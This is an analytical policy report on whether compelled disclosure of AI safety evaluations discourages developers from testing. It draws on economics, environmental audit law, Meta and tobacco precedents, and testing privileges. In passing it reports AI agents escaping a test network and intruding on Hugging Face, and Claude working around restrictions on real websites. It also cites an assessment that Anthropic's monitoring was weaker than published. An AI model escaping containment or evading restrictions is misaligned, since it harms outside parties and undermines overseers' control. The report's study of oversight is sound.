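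Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) gives the argument less support. It concludes that people who may keep quiet about what they learn have too much incentive to gather information, and that society is better off when sellers must disclose. Some information only helps a seller set a price, so society loses little if the seller doesn't collect it. However, Bar-Gill and Porat's *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that, under certain conditions, voluntary disclosure can be better if sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers usually do, because they learn a lot about a model while training it.

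None of this work fits AI safety tests exactly. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that gets a bad result can change its price but can't repair the product. When AI developers test whether agents can escape, they do so largely to prevent escapes. The model therefore leaves out a strong reason to keep testing despite disclosure, and much of what the public would lose if developers stopped.

The models also concern disclosure to customers. If the FTC keeps a developer's results confidential, customers learn nothing from them, and the developer's main risk is penalties. The models therefore apply better to laws that make developers publish their results than to subpoenas.

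Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, study a firm whose position is closer to that of a developer under investigation. The firm must disclose bad results but can hide them and risk a fine. In their model, stricter enforcement reduces hiding but also testing. One reason is that customers trust a silent firm more if an inspection has found nothing, which makes having no results more attractive.

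In the examples they explored, enforcing the duty often made society better off. But in one of them, imperfect enforcement works best, because the same policy covers several markets and stricter enforcement would greatly reduce testing in one market. Similarly, a penalty that makes AI developers more honest about chatbots' medical advice might discourage them from testing for hacking.

Dahm and colleagues also mention earlier work showing that unravelling returns if a firm can prove that it has no results. A full list of a developer's evaluations, like the one Alabama demanded, would similarly let an authority see which tests the developer hadn't run. If the list included no test for escapes, the authority could ask why.

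### Whether the public loses more than it gains

Compelled disclosure could make the public safer even if developers test less, because a test protects nobody if the developer ignores the result. Suppose developers run 100 tests, find ten faults and repair eight of them. If an authority saw the results, it could make them repair every fault they found. At the same rate of discovery, 80 tests would then lead to eight repairs, as before, so disclosure would make the public less safe only if developers ran fewer than 80 tests.

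If developers repair only half the faults they find, and compelled disclosure would make them repair all of them, they could drop up to half their tests before disclosure reduced the number of faults repaired. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest for developers that leave many known faults unrepaired. This calculation assumes that the dropped tests are as likely to find faults as the ones kept, which is optimistic if developers are trying to avoid bad news.

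It also treats all faults as equally harmful. In the example of the $2 million test, suppose that missing the fault would cost other people $500 million that the developer would never have to pay. If D is $70 million, testing would lose the developer $1 million on average, so it would skip the test and expose everyone else to an average loss of $50 million.

When a developer skips a test, how much an authority loses depends on the authority's other powers. The FTC would lose more than the European Commission, which can run the test itself. Authorities can also learn things from disclosure that a count of repaired faults leaves out, such as whether a developer lied to its customers. The economic models don't settle whether compelled disclosure does more good than harm, which depends on how many tests developers drop because of it and how many known faults they would leave unrepaired without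 it.

### Responses other than cancelling tests

A developer that fears disclosure doesn't have to cancel a test. The table lists its main options and whether the economic models capture them.

| Response | What an authority would find | Do the models capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run fewer tests | Fewer reports | Yes |
| Avoid tests likely to give bad news | Plenty of reports, mostly reassuring | Partly |
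| Write less down | Short reports and few staff messages | No |
| Send results to lawyers | A list of documents withheld as privileged | No |
| Publish less candid reports | Vague public statements, perhaps with fuller internal records | Partly |

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) models a seller who chooses which test to run and whether to publish the result. It finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. Unlike this seller, a developer that must hand over its results cannot withhold them, so it has even more reason to choose the test carefully.

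A developer can make a test less likely to find a problem by running it fewer times, without changing the test's name or purpose. Suppose an agent escapes from its test network in one of every 200 runs on average. The developer has about a 10% chance of seeing an escape in 20 runs and about a 92% chance in 500. If it does only 20 runs, it will probably see no escapes, and it can then truthfully report that it tested for them and found none.

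The models leave out the possibility that a developer writes less down, because in them a firm either has a result or doesn't. In a real company, several engineers may know about a fault that isn't in any document. Investigators can question them under oath, but first have to work out whom to ask. Missing records also hurt the developer, because an engineer who joins a year later can't learn from a test that nobody wrote up.

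If the developer sends the results to lawyers, a full record exists but few people can read it. The closest case in the models is a firm that successfully hides a bad result, except that sending results to lawyers can be lawful. Because the models treat the firm as a single decision-maker, they leave out the harm this secrecy does inside the company.

One way developers can publish less candidly is to leave out bad results, which the models cover well. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) points out that AI suppliers can promote favourable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks. But the models don't cover vague wording, such as a statement that testing "identified areas for improvement" when an agent escaped 14 times. Alabama gave developers a reason to write vaguely when it based some of its requests on OpenAI's published account.

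Compelled disclosure may also make developers less willing to let outsiders examine their models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers could be more willing to host evaluators inside the company if less were published about what the evaluators find. It also describes a compromise in which the evaluators control the report, and the developer can remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad.

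Most of these responses cost a developer less than giving up a useful test, so the developer would probably try them first. Suppose that D is $70 million, enough to make the developer drop the $2 million test. If keeping fewer records halves the chance of disclosure, D falls to $35 million and the test is worth $2.5 million again, as long as engineers can still repair what they find. The developer would then run as many tests as before but keep worse records of them, and a researcher who only counted tests would conclude that disclosure had done no harm.

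## Evidence from other industries and from AI developers

No study appears to have measured whether AI developers test less because authorities can demand the results. The closest evidence comes from industries where regulators or opponents in court had already used a company's own findings against it. US laws that protect environmental audits do not seem to have made companies audit more. Meta and the tobacco companies changed their research, but mostly by controlling what staff wrote, who saw it and where the work took place.

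### How much companies audit themselves

Many companies audit their own factories for compliance with environmental law. Since 1993, about half of US states have passed laws to encourage these audits. Privilege laws keep audit reports out of court, and immunity laws waive penalties for violations that a company finds and reports. If fear of disclosure discourages auditing, companies should audit more in states with privilege laws.

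Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, found that state privilege and immunity laws had no statistically significant effect on whether companies in a sample of S&P 500 firms chose to audit. Companies were more likely to audit if inspectors had visited them before, if they faced larger liabilities for contaminated sites, or if they were big enough to attract attention. The study estimated the decision to audit and compliance with the Clean Air Act together, because companies that choose to audit may differ from others in ways that also affect compliance.

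This is the most direct evidence against the claim that disclosure discourages testing, but it has limits. The effect was statistically insignificant, but the sample may have been too small to detect a real one. State privilege laws also don't generally bind federal regulators, so a company whose audit was protected in Texas could still have to show it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). And large companies with many factories had strong reasons to audit anyway, while an AI start-up deciding whether to pay for an optional test may not.

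Few other researchers have measured auditing itself. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, explains that companies don't have to tell the EPA about their audit programmes, so nobody has a complete list of them. Hester (2022) found that there were still no comprehensive data on whether audit privileges promote good behaviour or hinder enforcement.

### What companies report

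The EPA's 1995 Audit Policy reduces fines for companies that find, promptly report and correct violations. The agency called use of the policy "widespread" because about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations by October 1999.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared 137 Audit Policy cases, in which companies had disclosed about 3,400 violations, with the EPA's ordinary cases from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report something or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17.0% of those in ordinary cases. The average fine in the Audit Policy cases, before any reduction for disclosure, was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. One company, GTE, accounted for hundreds of violations because it had not told authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 telecommunications sites.

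The way the EPA reduces fines may explain this pattern. It waives the punitive part of a fine but still charges the company for what it saved by breaking the rules. Suppose the full fine is F, the punitive share is x, and the EPA has a probability p of finding the violation by itself. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), while one that stays silent pays pF on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

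x > 1 − p.

In GTE's case the punitive share was 98%, so reporting saved money as long as the EPA had more than a 2% chance of finding out. If a company had saved a lot of money by not installing a filter, the punitive share might be only 40%, and reporting would save money only if the chance of discovery was above 60%.

Pfaff and Sanchirico could not see audits that companies kept to themselves. If a company found a serious leak and repaired it without telling anyone, the public would benefit but the repair would not appear in their data. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much companies audit. They do show that companies can submit many voluntary reports but few serious ones, so a regulator that judges AI developers by how many incidents they report could be misled.

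Enforcement seems to affect disclosure more than privilege does. *Turning Themselves In*, a working paper by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the authorities had recently inspected or taken action against them. It also found some evidence that immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but none that privilege laws did. Companies may also disclose because they expect better treatment later. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators took self-reporting as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources elsewhere.

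### Whether privilege improves compliance

Even if privilege doesn't make companies audit more often, it could make the audits franker and more useful. Stafford also examined compliance, as did Khanna and Widyawati, and Guerrero and Innes (2008) examined pollution in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, but their results conflict.

| Study | Sample | Result where audits were privileged | Main weakness |
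|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford | About 9,500 hazardous-waste facilities, 1992–2001 | Fewer detected violations | Counts a facility with one minor violation the same as one with many serious ones |
| Khanna and Widyawati | Facilities of S&P 500 firms | Worse compliance with the Clean Air Act | Covers only very large companies |
| Guerrero and Innes | 93 industries in 50 states, 1989–2003 | Toxic emissions about 8% to 16% lower | Relies on emissions that companies reported themselves |

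Stafford estimated that, without audit policies, inspectors would find a violation at a typical facility in 21% of years. The estimate was 18% under the federal policy and 15% if the state also had a privilege law. Inspectors visited less often in states with privilege alone, which would reduce the violations they found, but she tried to correct for this. The federal policy had no statistically significant effect on violations in most regions.

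Guerrero and Innes found that privilege lowered emissions but full immunity raised them by about 5% to 12%. They think companies that expect to escape penalties take less care to prevent pollution. They attribute the benefits of privilege to more auditing, which they did not measure. Khanna and Widyawati measured it and found no increase. Privilege may have improved the audits companies were already doing, or states that passed privilege laws may have differed in other ways that none of these studies fully captured.

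Environmental auditors also differ from AI testers in that they mostly check a site against written rules, such as whether a drum of waste has the right label. AI testers often look for behaviour that no rule describes and no regulator has asked about. AI developers therefore have more freedom to leave out tests that might embarrass them, so disclosure could affect them more than it affected these factories.

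### Meta's research after the 2021 leaks

Meta's experience is closer to that of AI developers because its researchers studied how a new product affected people. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company, then called Facebook. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of 12 problems, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it harmed.

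After Meta's findings leaked, politicians questioned the company about them and people suing it cited them. Companies fear the same consequences from a subpoena, although a leak is not compelled disclosure.

In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on documents that four current and former Meta employees had given to Congress. The documents indicated that Meta had changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, about six weeks after the leaks. Meta suggested two ways to reduce the risk, neither of which required cancelling a study. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

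The whistleblowers also said Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children in its virtual-reality products. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said his manager had ordered him to delete a recording in which a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother. Meta said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It accused the whistleblowers of using a few examples to support a false narrative, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety.

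That number would be more informative if Meta had also said how many studies it approved before the leaks and how many it had since refused. It would also include any study whose main finding a lawyer had removed. If the whistleblowers are right, Meta could have run as much research as before and learned less from it.

One well-known example doesn't fit this explanation. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, republished a Reuters report on court filings alleging that Meta had shut down research into Facebook's effects on mental health. In that 2020 project, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said it ended the work because the method was flawed. The project came before Haugen's leaks, so it can't be evidence that the leaks made Meta do less research. Companies may bury findings simply because they are bad for business.

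### Lawyers' advice to Meta's researchers

A District of Columbia lawsuit against Meta produced better evidence of motive. The District sued in October 2023 under its consumer protection law, and Meta began handing over documents the following January. In 2025 Meta asked for four of them back, saying they contained confidential legal advice. The four documents were messages that Meta researchers had exchanged between November 2022 and July 2023, when families and others were already suing the company over teenagers' mental health.

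Judge Yvonne Williams read the four messages in private and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* of October 2025. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their work showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable because of their stage of development. The lawyers' reason was that government investigators could use the research. The third concerned lawyers' efforts, prompted by the lawsuits, to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned legal advice on a presentation that researchers had planned to give executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

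The third document matters most here because it suggests that legal risk can affect both whether a company does a study and how it reports the results. The presentation also matters because changing it could have affected what Meta's own decision-makers learned.

Williams ordered Meta to give the documents to the District. She accepted that the documents were generally privileged and that Meta had not waived the privilege when an executive publicly denied that the company buried research it disliked. But she applied the crime-fraud exception because she found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, though she did not decide whether it had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

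Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, but two California courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents that month. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court, which had sworn statements from the employees involved, found no evidence that Meta had destroyed the research. The versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that lawyers may advise a client in confidence on what to research in future, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

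In June a federal magistrate judge again refused to apply the exception but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In July the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's orders because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" in them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the decision doesn't mean the appeal judges fully agreed with her.

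Under the California approach, an AI developer's lawyers could advise it in confidence not to run a test. An authority could still point out that the test was missing but would probably not learn why. Under Williams's approach, the advice could become evidence, at least when the developer is already facing lawsuits. The Chamber and NetChoice argue that this uncertainty will discourage companies from asking their lawyers for help. If it discourages them from asking how to remove bad findings, safety researchers may benefit.

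The four documents are stronger evidence than the whistleblowers' later recollections, because the researchers wrote them at the time and Meta did not dispute their accuracy in court. Still, they are researchers' accounts of what lawyers told them, and they don't show how many studies Meta cancelled or how much work it would have done without the lawsuits.

### Internal research in the 2026 trials

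Meta's lawyers were right to expect that opponents would use the company's research in court. At a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026, a young woman's lawyers showed jurors a study called Project MYST. Meta and the University of Chicago had surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found that parental supervision did little to prevent compulsive use of social media. Meta's lawyers argued that the plaintiff's difficulties came from her home life rather than from Instagram.

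The jury found against Meta, as did a jury in New Mexico, where the state had accused the company of failing to protect children from abusers. The New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. Meta said it would appeal. According to NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), both juries concluded that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms.

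Juries don't explain which evidence persuaded them, so nobody can say how much of either verdict was due to Meta's own research. NYU stresses the contribution of its own people. Damon McCoy, one of its researchers, and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta executive, testified in New Mexico, and the trial included references to a study of Instagram they wrote with Laura Edelson. Meta would have faced that study even if it had done no research itself. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model once it is on sale, but they can't easily test a prototype that never leaves the company.

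New Mexico accused Meta of leaving dangers in place while reassuring the public. Under the economic argument, penalizing that conduct should discourage research much less than penalizing a company for faults it found and fixed. A cautious lawyer might still conclude from the Los Angeles trial that a company's safest legal course is not to commission studies.

### Tobacco companies' missing laboratories

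In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that US tobacco companies had a "gentleman's agreement" not to do certain biological research on smoking and health in their own laboratories, because they feared that the results would help smokers who sued them. She based her findings on a nine-month trial and a huge number of internal documents.

In 1970 R.J. Reynolds closed a laboratory that studied the effects of smoke on animals and dismissed 26 of its scientists. The following year Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Cologne, Germany, where it could do sensitive experiments far from American courts. One of Philip Morris's research directors wrote a note about sending documents to Cologne and destroying important letters that reached him at home.

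Philip Morris also ran a laboratory in Virginia, where Victor DeNoble found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine. That suggested nicotine was addictive, which the industry denied. The company made him withdraw a paper a journal had accepted, and closed his laboratory in 1984. DeNoble told Congress about his work in 1994, after the company released him from a confidentiality agreement.

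The tobacco case shows that fear of lawsuits can make an industry avoid research for decades. It is a poor guide to how often this happens, because investigators studied these companies after finding evidence of fraud. The companies also had unusually little to gain from research, since a cigarette maker could not remove the cancer risk and keep selling much the same product. But an AI developer whose agents escape from a test can often repair the network, and it needs the test to find out how.

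Philip Morris's purchase in Cologne may be the more useful precedent. The company kept the knowledge but moved it away from the people likely to demand it. An AI developer could do something similar by running sensitive evaluations through a foreign subsidiary or an outside contractor. American courts can often order a company to produce documents that its subsidiary holds abroad, so this approach would be less effective now than in the 1970s.

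### What AI developers have said and published

No leading AI developer appears to have said publicly that it cancelled a safety test because an authority might demand the results. This silence is weak evidence that none has done so, since admitting it would invite further questions from investigators. The closest thing to an admission comes from METR researchers, who worried that their report on the July intrusion would discourage other developers from inviting evaluators in.

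Developers became less open in 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report it usually publishes with a new model, saying that the model was not at the frontier. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available a few weeks before it published the model's safety documentation.

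These changes fit the argument that companies say less when their words can be used against them, but they are weak evidence for it. They came before the subpoenas and information requests of 2026, and competition to release models quickly could explain them just as well. The index also changed its criteria between the two editions and covers many subjects besides safety tests, such as training data and computing power. The changes also don't show that companies tested less, because a company can run more tests while publishing less about them.

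OpenAI's behaviour after the intrusion suggests the opposite. Six days after Alabama's subpoena, the company published details that its July post had left out, including the June warning. OpenAI may have expected the facts to come out anyway and preferred to present them itself. If so, the prospect of compelled disclosure made it more candid. But the August report still left out the agents' prompt, and it described an incident that OpenAI could no longer hide. A developer faces a different choice when deciding whether to publish an embarrassing result that nobody outside knows about.

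### Changes in testing after the summer of 2026

Anthropic made the clearest change in testing by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic suspended access even though it called the impact minimal.

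The suspension probably makes the tests less realistic, and so less informative for Anthropic. A test on a simulated website can show whether a model tries to get around a login page, but it may not show how the model behaves among millions of real pages that its testers didn't design.

It would be wrong to blame disclosure for the suspension, which followed incidents in which live access had affected outsiders. A careful company might have done the same even if no authority could ever see its records. The timing doesn't show whether disclosure played a part, because news that the European Commission had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI appeared on the day of Anthropic's announcement, and the FTC sent its demands five days later.

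Authorities were also asking directly for fewer dangerous tests, as the fifteen attorneys general did in their August letter to OpenAI. If OpenAI ran fewer hacking tests that autumn, it might have done so because it feared creating records, was complying with the states' request, or was repairing its network first. Comparing the number of tests before and after August would not show which reason applied.

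A better study would compare the same kinds of tests at developers that did and did not face demands. It would need to record how many times each developer ran a test, how hard the testers tried to make the model fail, who received the results and what the developer fixed. Such a comparison would be difficult because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and the Commission sent requests to more than 30 developers in August, so few suitable companies remain for comparison. Each new model is also more capable than the last, which changes the tests a developer needs.

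Most of the data needed to measure the effect on safety testing are not public. OpenAI's answer to Alabama's request for its hacking evaluations would provide some of them. A dated list of those evaluations would show whether OpenAI cut back on testing after the subpoena arrived. The list would omit tests that staff proposed but managers or lawyers rejected, so investigators would also need the messages about those tests.

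### What unpublished material added to Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports shows what an outsider can learn from material a developer doesn't publish. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July. METR examined the reasoning behind that conclusion. The FTC also wants information from METR.

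METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

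Someone who read only the public report could therefore have agreed with its conclusion while trusting Anthropic's monitoring too much. That misplaced trust would matter more for later models. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, it may rise as they improve, and monitoring would then have to catch problems that now seldom arise. A regulator with only the published report might not realise that it should ask about monitoring first.

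This was a single review of one company, Anthropic, which shared the examples voluntarily. METR's work therefore supports giving qualified outsiders access to unpublished evidence, whether or not the law compels it. It can't show whether Anthropic's staff would have recorded the examples as frankly if they had expected the FTC to read them.

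## Laws that protect self-testing and laws that require it

Legislatures and courts have long worried that companies will stop looking for faults if authorities can use what they find against them. The four main responses are to let a company withhold its test results, reduce its penalty if it reports and fixes a fault, let officials read the results but not use them to punish the company, and make testing compulsory. Regulators learn much more under some of these rules than others, and a badly written rule can protect a company that finds a danger and does nothing about it.

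### The self-critical analysis privilege

In 1970 the plaintiff in a malpractice suit against a Washington, D.C., hospital asked for the minutes of a staff committee that had reviewed a patient's death. A federal judge refused the request. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995), the judge thought doctors would not criticise their colleagues candidly if the criticism could become evidence. Lawyers call this protection the self-critical analysis privilege. Most US states have since passed laws protecting medical reviews of this kind, but courts have been reluctant to extend the privilege to other organisations.

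The D.C. Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. TRW, Inc.* (1980) is the closest precedent for the FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. TRW, a credit-reporting company, expected an FTC complaint in 1972 and sent its own auditors to check whether its branches were obeying the law. The auditors wrote up the problems they saw, and branch managers replied with their planned corrections. When the FTC issued a subpoena, TRW handed over more than 30,000 pages but withheld 167 of these reports and replies.

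The court ordered TRW to produce them. It left open whether the privilege existed in private lawsuits, but noted that courts had refused it "with apparent uniformity" when a government agency wanted the documents. Congress had also given the FTC broad power to demand documents, and the court saw no room for judges to add an exception. The FTC now uses civil investigative demands in consumer protection cases, but its power to issue them is similarly broad, so a developer that claimed the privilege would probably lose for the same reasons.

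The U.S. Supreme Court considered the worry about candour in *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990). Rosalie Tung had accused the university of denying her tenure because of her race, sex and national origin. The commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, demanded colleagues' confidential assessments of her and of five men. The university argued that academics would write blander assessments if investigators could read them.

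The Court ruled unanimously against the university and called the harm speculative. It accepted that some assessors might become less frank, but said others might support their criticism with specific examples. Engineers could react in the same way, by writing that an agent escaped in 14 of 2,000 runs rather than that it was "out of control". But the Court was also speculating, and the messages between Meta's researchers suggest that staff sometimes remove findings as well as strong wording. The Court also reasoned that Congress had already chosen a milder protection, by making it a crime for the commission's staff to publicise such material before a case begins.

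In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that the self-critical analysis privilege does not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews. Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship, said he had slipped on oil leaking from a defective fitting, and he asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The court reasoned that companies would "rarely, if ever" abandon safety reviews, because they want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. It pointed out that car makers had continued testing even after an internal memo about the cost of safety exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages.

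That prediction looks too confident, given that tobacco companies avoided some research for decades. The court's objection to secrecy is stronger. The court reasoned that if safety reviews were privileged, people injured by a product such as cigarettes would struggle to prove that its maker had known about the danger.

The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to protecting investigations done after an accident, because people may speak less freely when a lawsuit is already likely. In a private lawsuit, OpenAI would therefore have a better chance of protecting staff opinions about the July intrusion than its routine tests of models before release. It would probably be unable to protect either from the FTC.

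### Audit and self-test privileges

Some legislatures have created the protection that courts refused. The *Texas Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2017) lets a company keep the findings of a voluntary audit out of civil and administrative cases. The protection covers interviews, photographs and laboratory results, but not data that the law already requires the company to collect. A judge can order disclosure of any part of the audit that shows a violation the company did not promptly start to correct.

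A state privilege has little effect on federal regulators. According to Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*, a federal court refused to apply the Texas privilege in an air pollution case, relying heavily on the EPA's view that such laws "shield evidence of wrongdoing". An EPA memo by Herman, Perciasepe and colleagues noted that a state must be able to enforce the federal programmes it runs, and that some state audit laws limited the information it could get. Illinois repealed its audit privilege in 2005, according to *State Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws & Self-Disclosure Laws and Policies*. If Texas created a similar privilege for AI tests, the FTC could probably still demand the results.

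Congress created a more careful privilege in 1996 for lenders that check whether they discriminate. A bank might send two testers to apply for a loan, alike in everything except race, and compare how its staff treat them. Red-teamers do something similar when they pose as users of a model. The U.S. Code sets out the privilege, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives the details in the CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*. The main conditions are:

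- The bank must run the test voluntarily. A test that the law or an authority requires does not qualify.
- The test must be designed to check compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending.
- It must produce new facts. A fresh analysis of old loan files is not protected.
- If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the bank must correct the cause and compensate any real applicant whom the test identified as a likely victim.

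The bank can then withhold the results, the data and its staff's opinions from an agency investigating compliance with the act. It can't conceal that it ran a test, or the test's method, scope and dates. If a court later finds a violation, or the bank admits one, the agency can obtain the results to help decide the penalty.

A similar rule for AI would protect a red-team exercise but not a study of existing customer logs. It would also discourage publication, because a bank loses the privilege if it voluntarily reveals any part of the results. A developer that published one reassuring success rate would have to let the regulator see the rest. That would stop it from publishing selectively, but a cautious developer might publish only what the law required.

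### Lower penalties for reporting and fixing a fault

A reduced penalty gives a company a reason to test for faults and disclose them. Under the federal Audit Policy, EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if the company found the violation through a voluntary audit or similar system, reported it within 21 days and corrected it, usually within 60. A company that found the violation by chance can still get a 75% reduction. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or that the company found through legally required tests.

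The company reports the violation but doesn't normally have to hand over the whole audit. The EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) promises that the agency won't routinely request audit reports to start investigations, but it may ask for the information it needs if it has independent evidence of a violation. More than half of the companies in a 1995 survey cited by the EPA said they would audit more in return for lower penalties, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

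The 21 days start when any employee has good reason to believe that a violation may have occurred. A similar rule for AI developers would put pressure on them to take early warnings seriously. If it had applied to the suspicious scanning that OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged on 27 June, the company would have had until 18 July to report it. OpenAI says it detected the Hugging Face intrusion on 19 July, one day after that deadline.

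Texas has gone further in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter of state law that contains the act's main rules, bars courts from finding a company liable for a violation that the company discovers through "adversarial testing or red-team testing". That clause doesn't require the company to report or fix the violation. The law also gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them, but a company that discovered the violation itself could argue that it doesn't need this protection.

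The clause may seldom matter, because most of the law's bans apply only to harm that a company intended. A test usually reveals behaviour that nobody wanted, which would not be a violation. But if a developer found that its chatbot encouraged users to hurt themselves and kept selling it for a year, Texas might argue that the delay showed intent. The developer could reply that it had discovered the problem by red-teaming and so could not be liable. A judge would probably look for a way to avoid that result, but the clause's wording gives little basis for doing so.

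The defence doesn't make the test secret. After a complaint, the attorney general can still ask for the system's known limitations and any metrics the company uses to evaluate it.

### Confidential reporting and use restrictions

Aviation regulators often learn about mistakes by agreeing not to punish them. American pilots can report their own errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The FAA may not use a report to take action against the pilot unless it involves an accident or a crime.

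If the FAA learns of the error in another way, it can still record a violation, but it normally won't fine or suspend a pilot who reported an unintentional error within ten days and has no recent violations. Pilots have less reason to fear reporting to NASA because it can't punish them. An organisation like the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but can't fine developers, could receive similar reports from AI developers.

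Another aviation programme is a closer parallel to a demand for model logs. Airlines analyse data from routine flights to find problems such as unstable landings, and they share combined figures with the FAA. If the FAA has approved an airline's programme, the agency won't use the data against the airline or its staff, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals stronger protection. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, which studies errors at many hospitals and advises them. Courts and regulators can still obtain the patient's medical records, but they generally can't obtain the analysis, apart from a narrow exception for criminal cases. Regulators therefore learn about national trends but may not learn what a particular hospital concluded about its own error. Hospitals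 have tried to use the act to withhold reports that state law required them to keep, but the Florida Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that they could not.

AI would be harder to fit into such a system. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so NASA can describe an error without revealing who made it. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a description of an unusual test could easily identify the company that ran it.

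Lawmakers would also have to decide whether officials can use evidence they find by following up a confidential report. Under the Texas environmental audit act, if another law lets an agency read a privileged audit, the agency generally can't use evidence it found with the audit's help, and it has to prove that its evidence came from somewhere else. Under such a rule, if the FTC read a confidential AI test report in March and a journalist exposed the same fault in May, the FTC would have to show that its case came from the journalist's work. It could do this by keeping the staff who read confidential reports away from its investigators.

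### A duty to test

A developer that is legally required to test its models cannot choose to stay ignorant of their risks. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing that reflects the "state of the art". The code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also generally expects them to use independent outside evaluators. A provider that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

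Illinois will also require annual independent audits starting in 2028. An auditor can verify that a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately. Auditors will find it harder to object when a developer skips a test that it never promised and that no other company runs.

A duty based on the state of the art can include a new test once other developers start using it, but someone has to invent the test first. No regulator could have required developers to check for agents' improvised message boards before anyone knew that agents would build them. The duty may also slightly discourage developers from inventing tests, since a developer that publishes a useful new test may then have to run it on every later model.

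The EU code tries to address this by requiring open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of tasks. A regulator could set a minimum effort, such as 2,000 hours for each model, and insist that the testers' pay doesn't depend on whether the model is released. It could check the hours, but it couldn't easily tell whether the testers had been imaginative. The European Commission can also devise its own tests and run them under Article 92.

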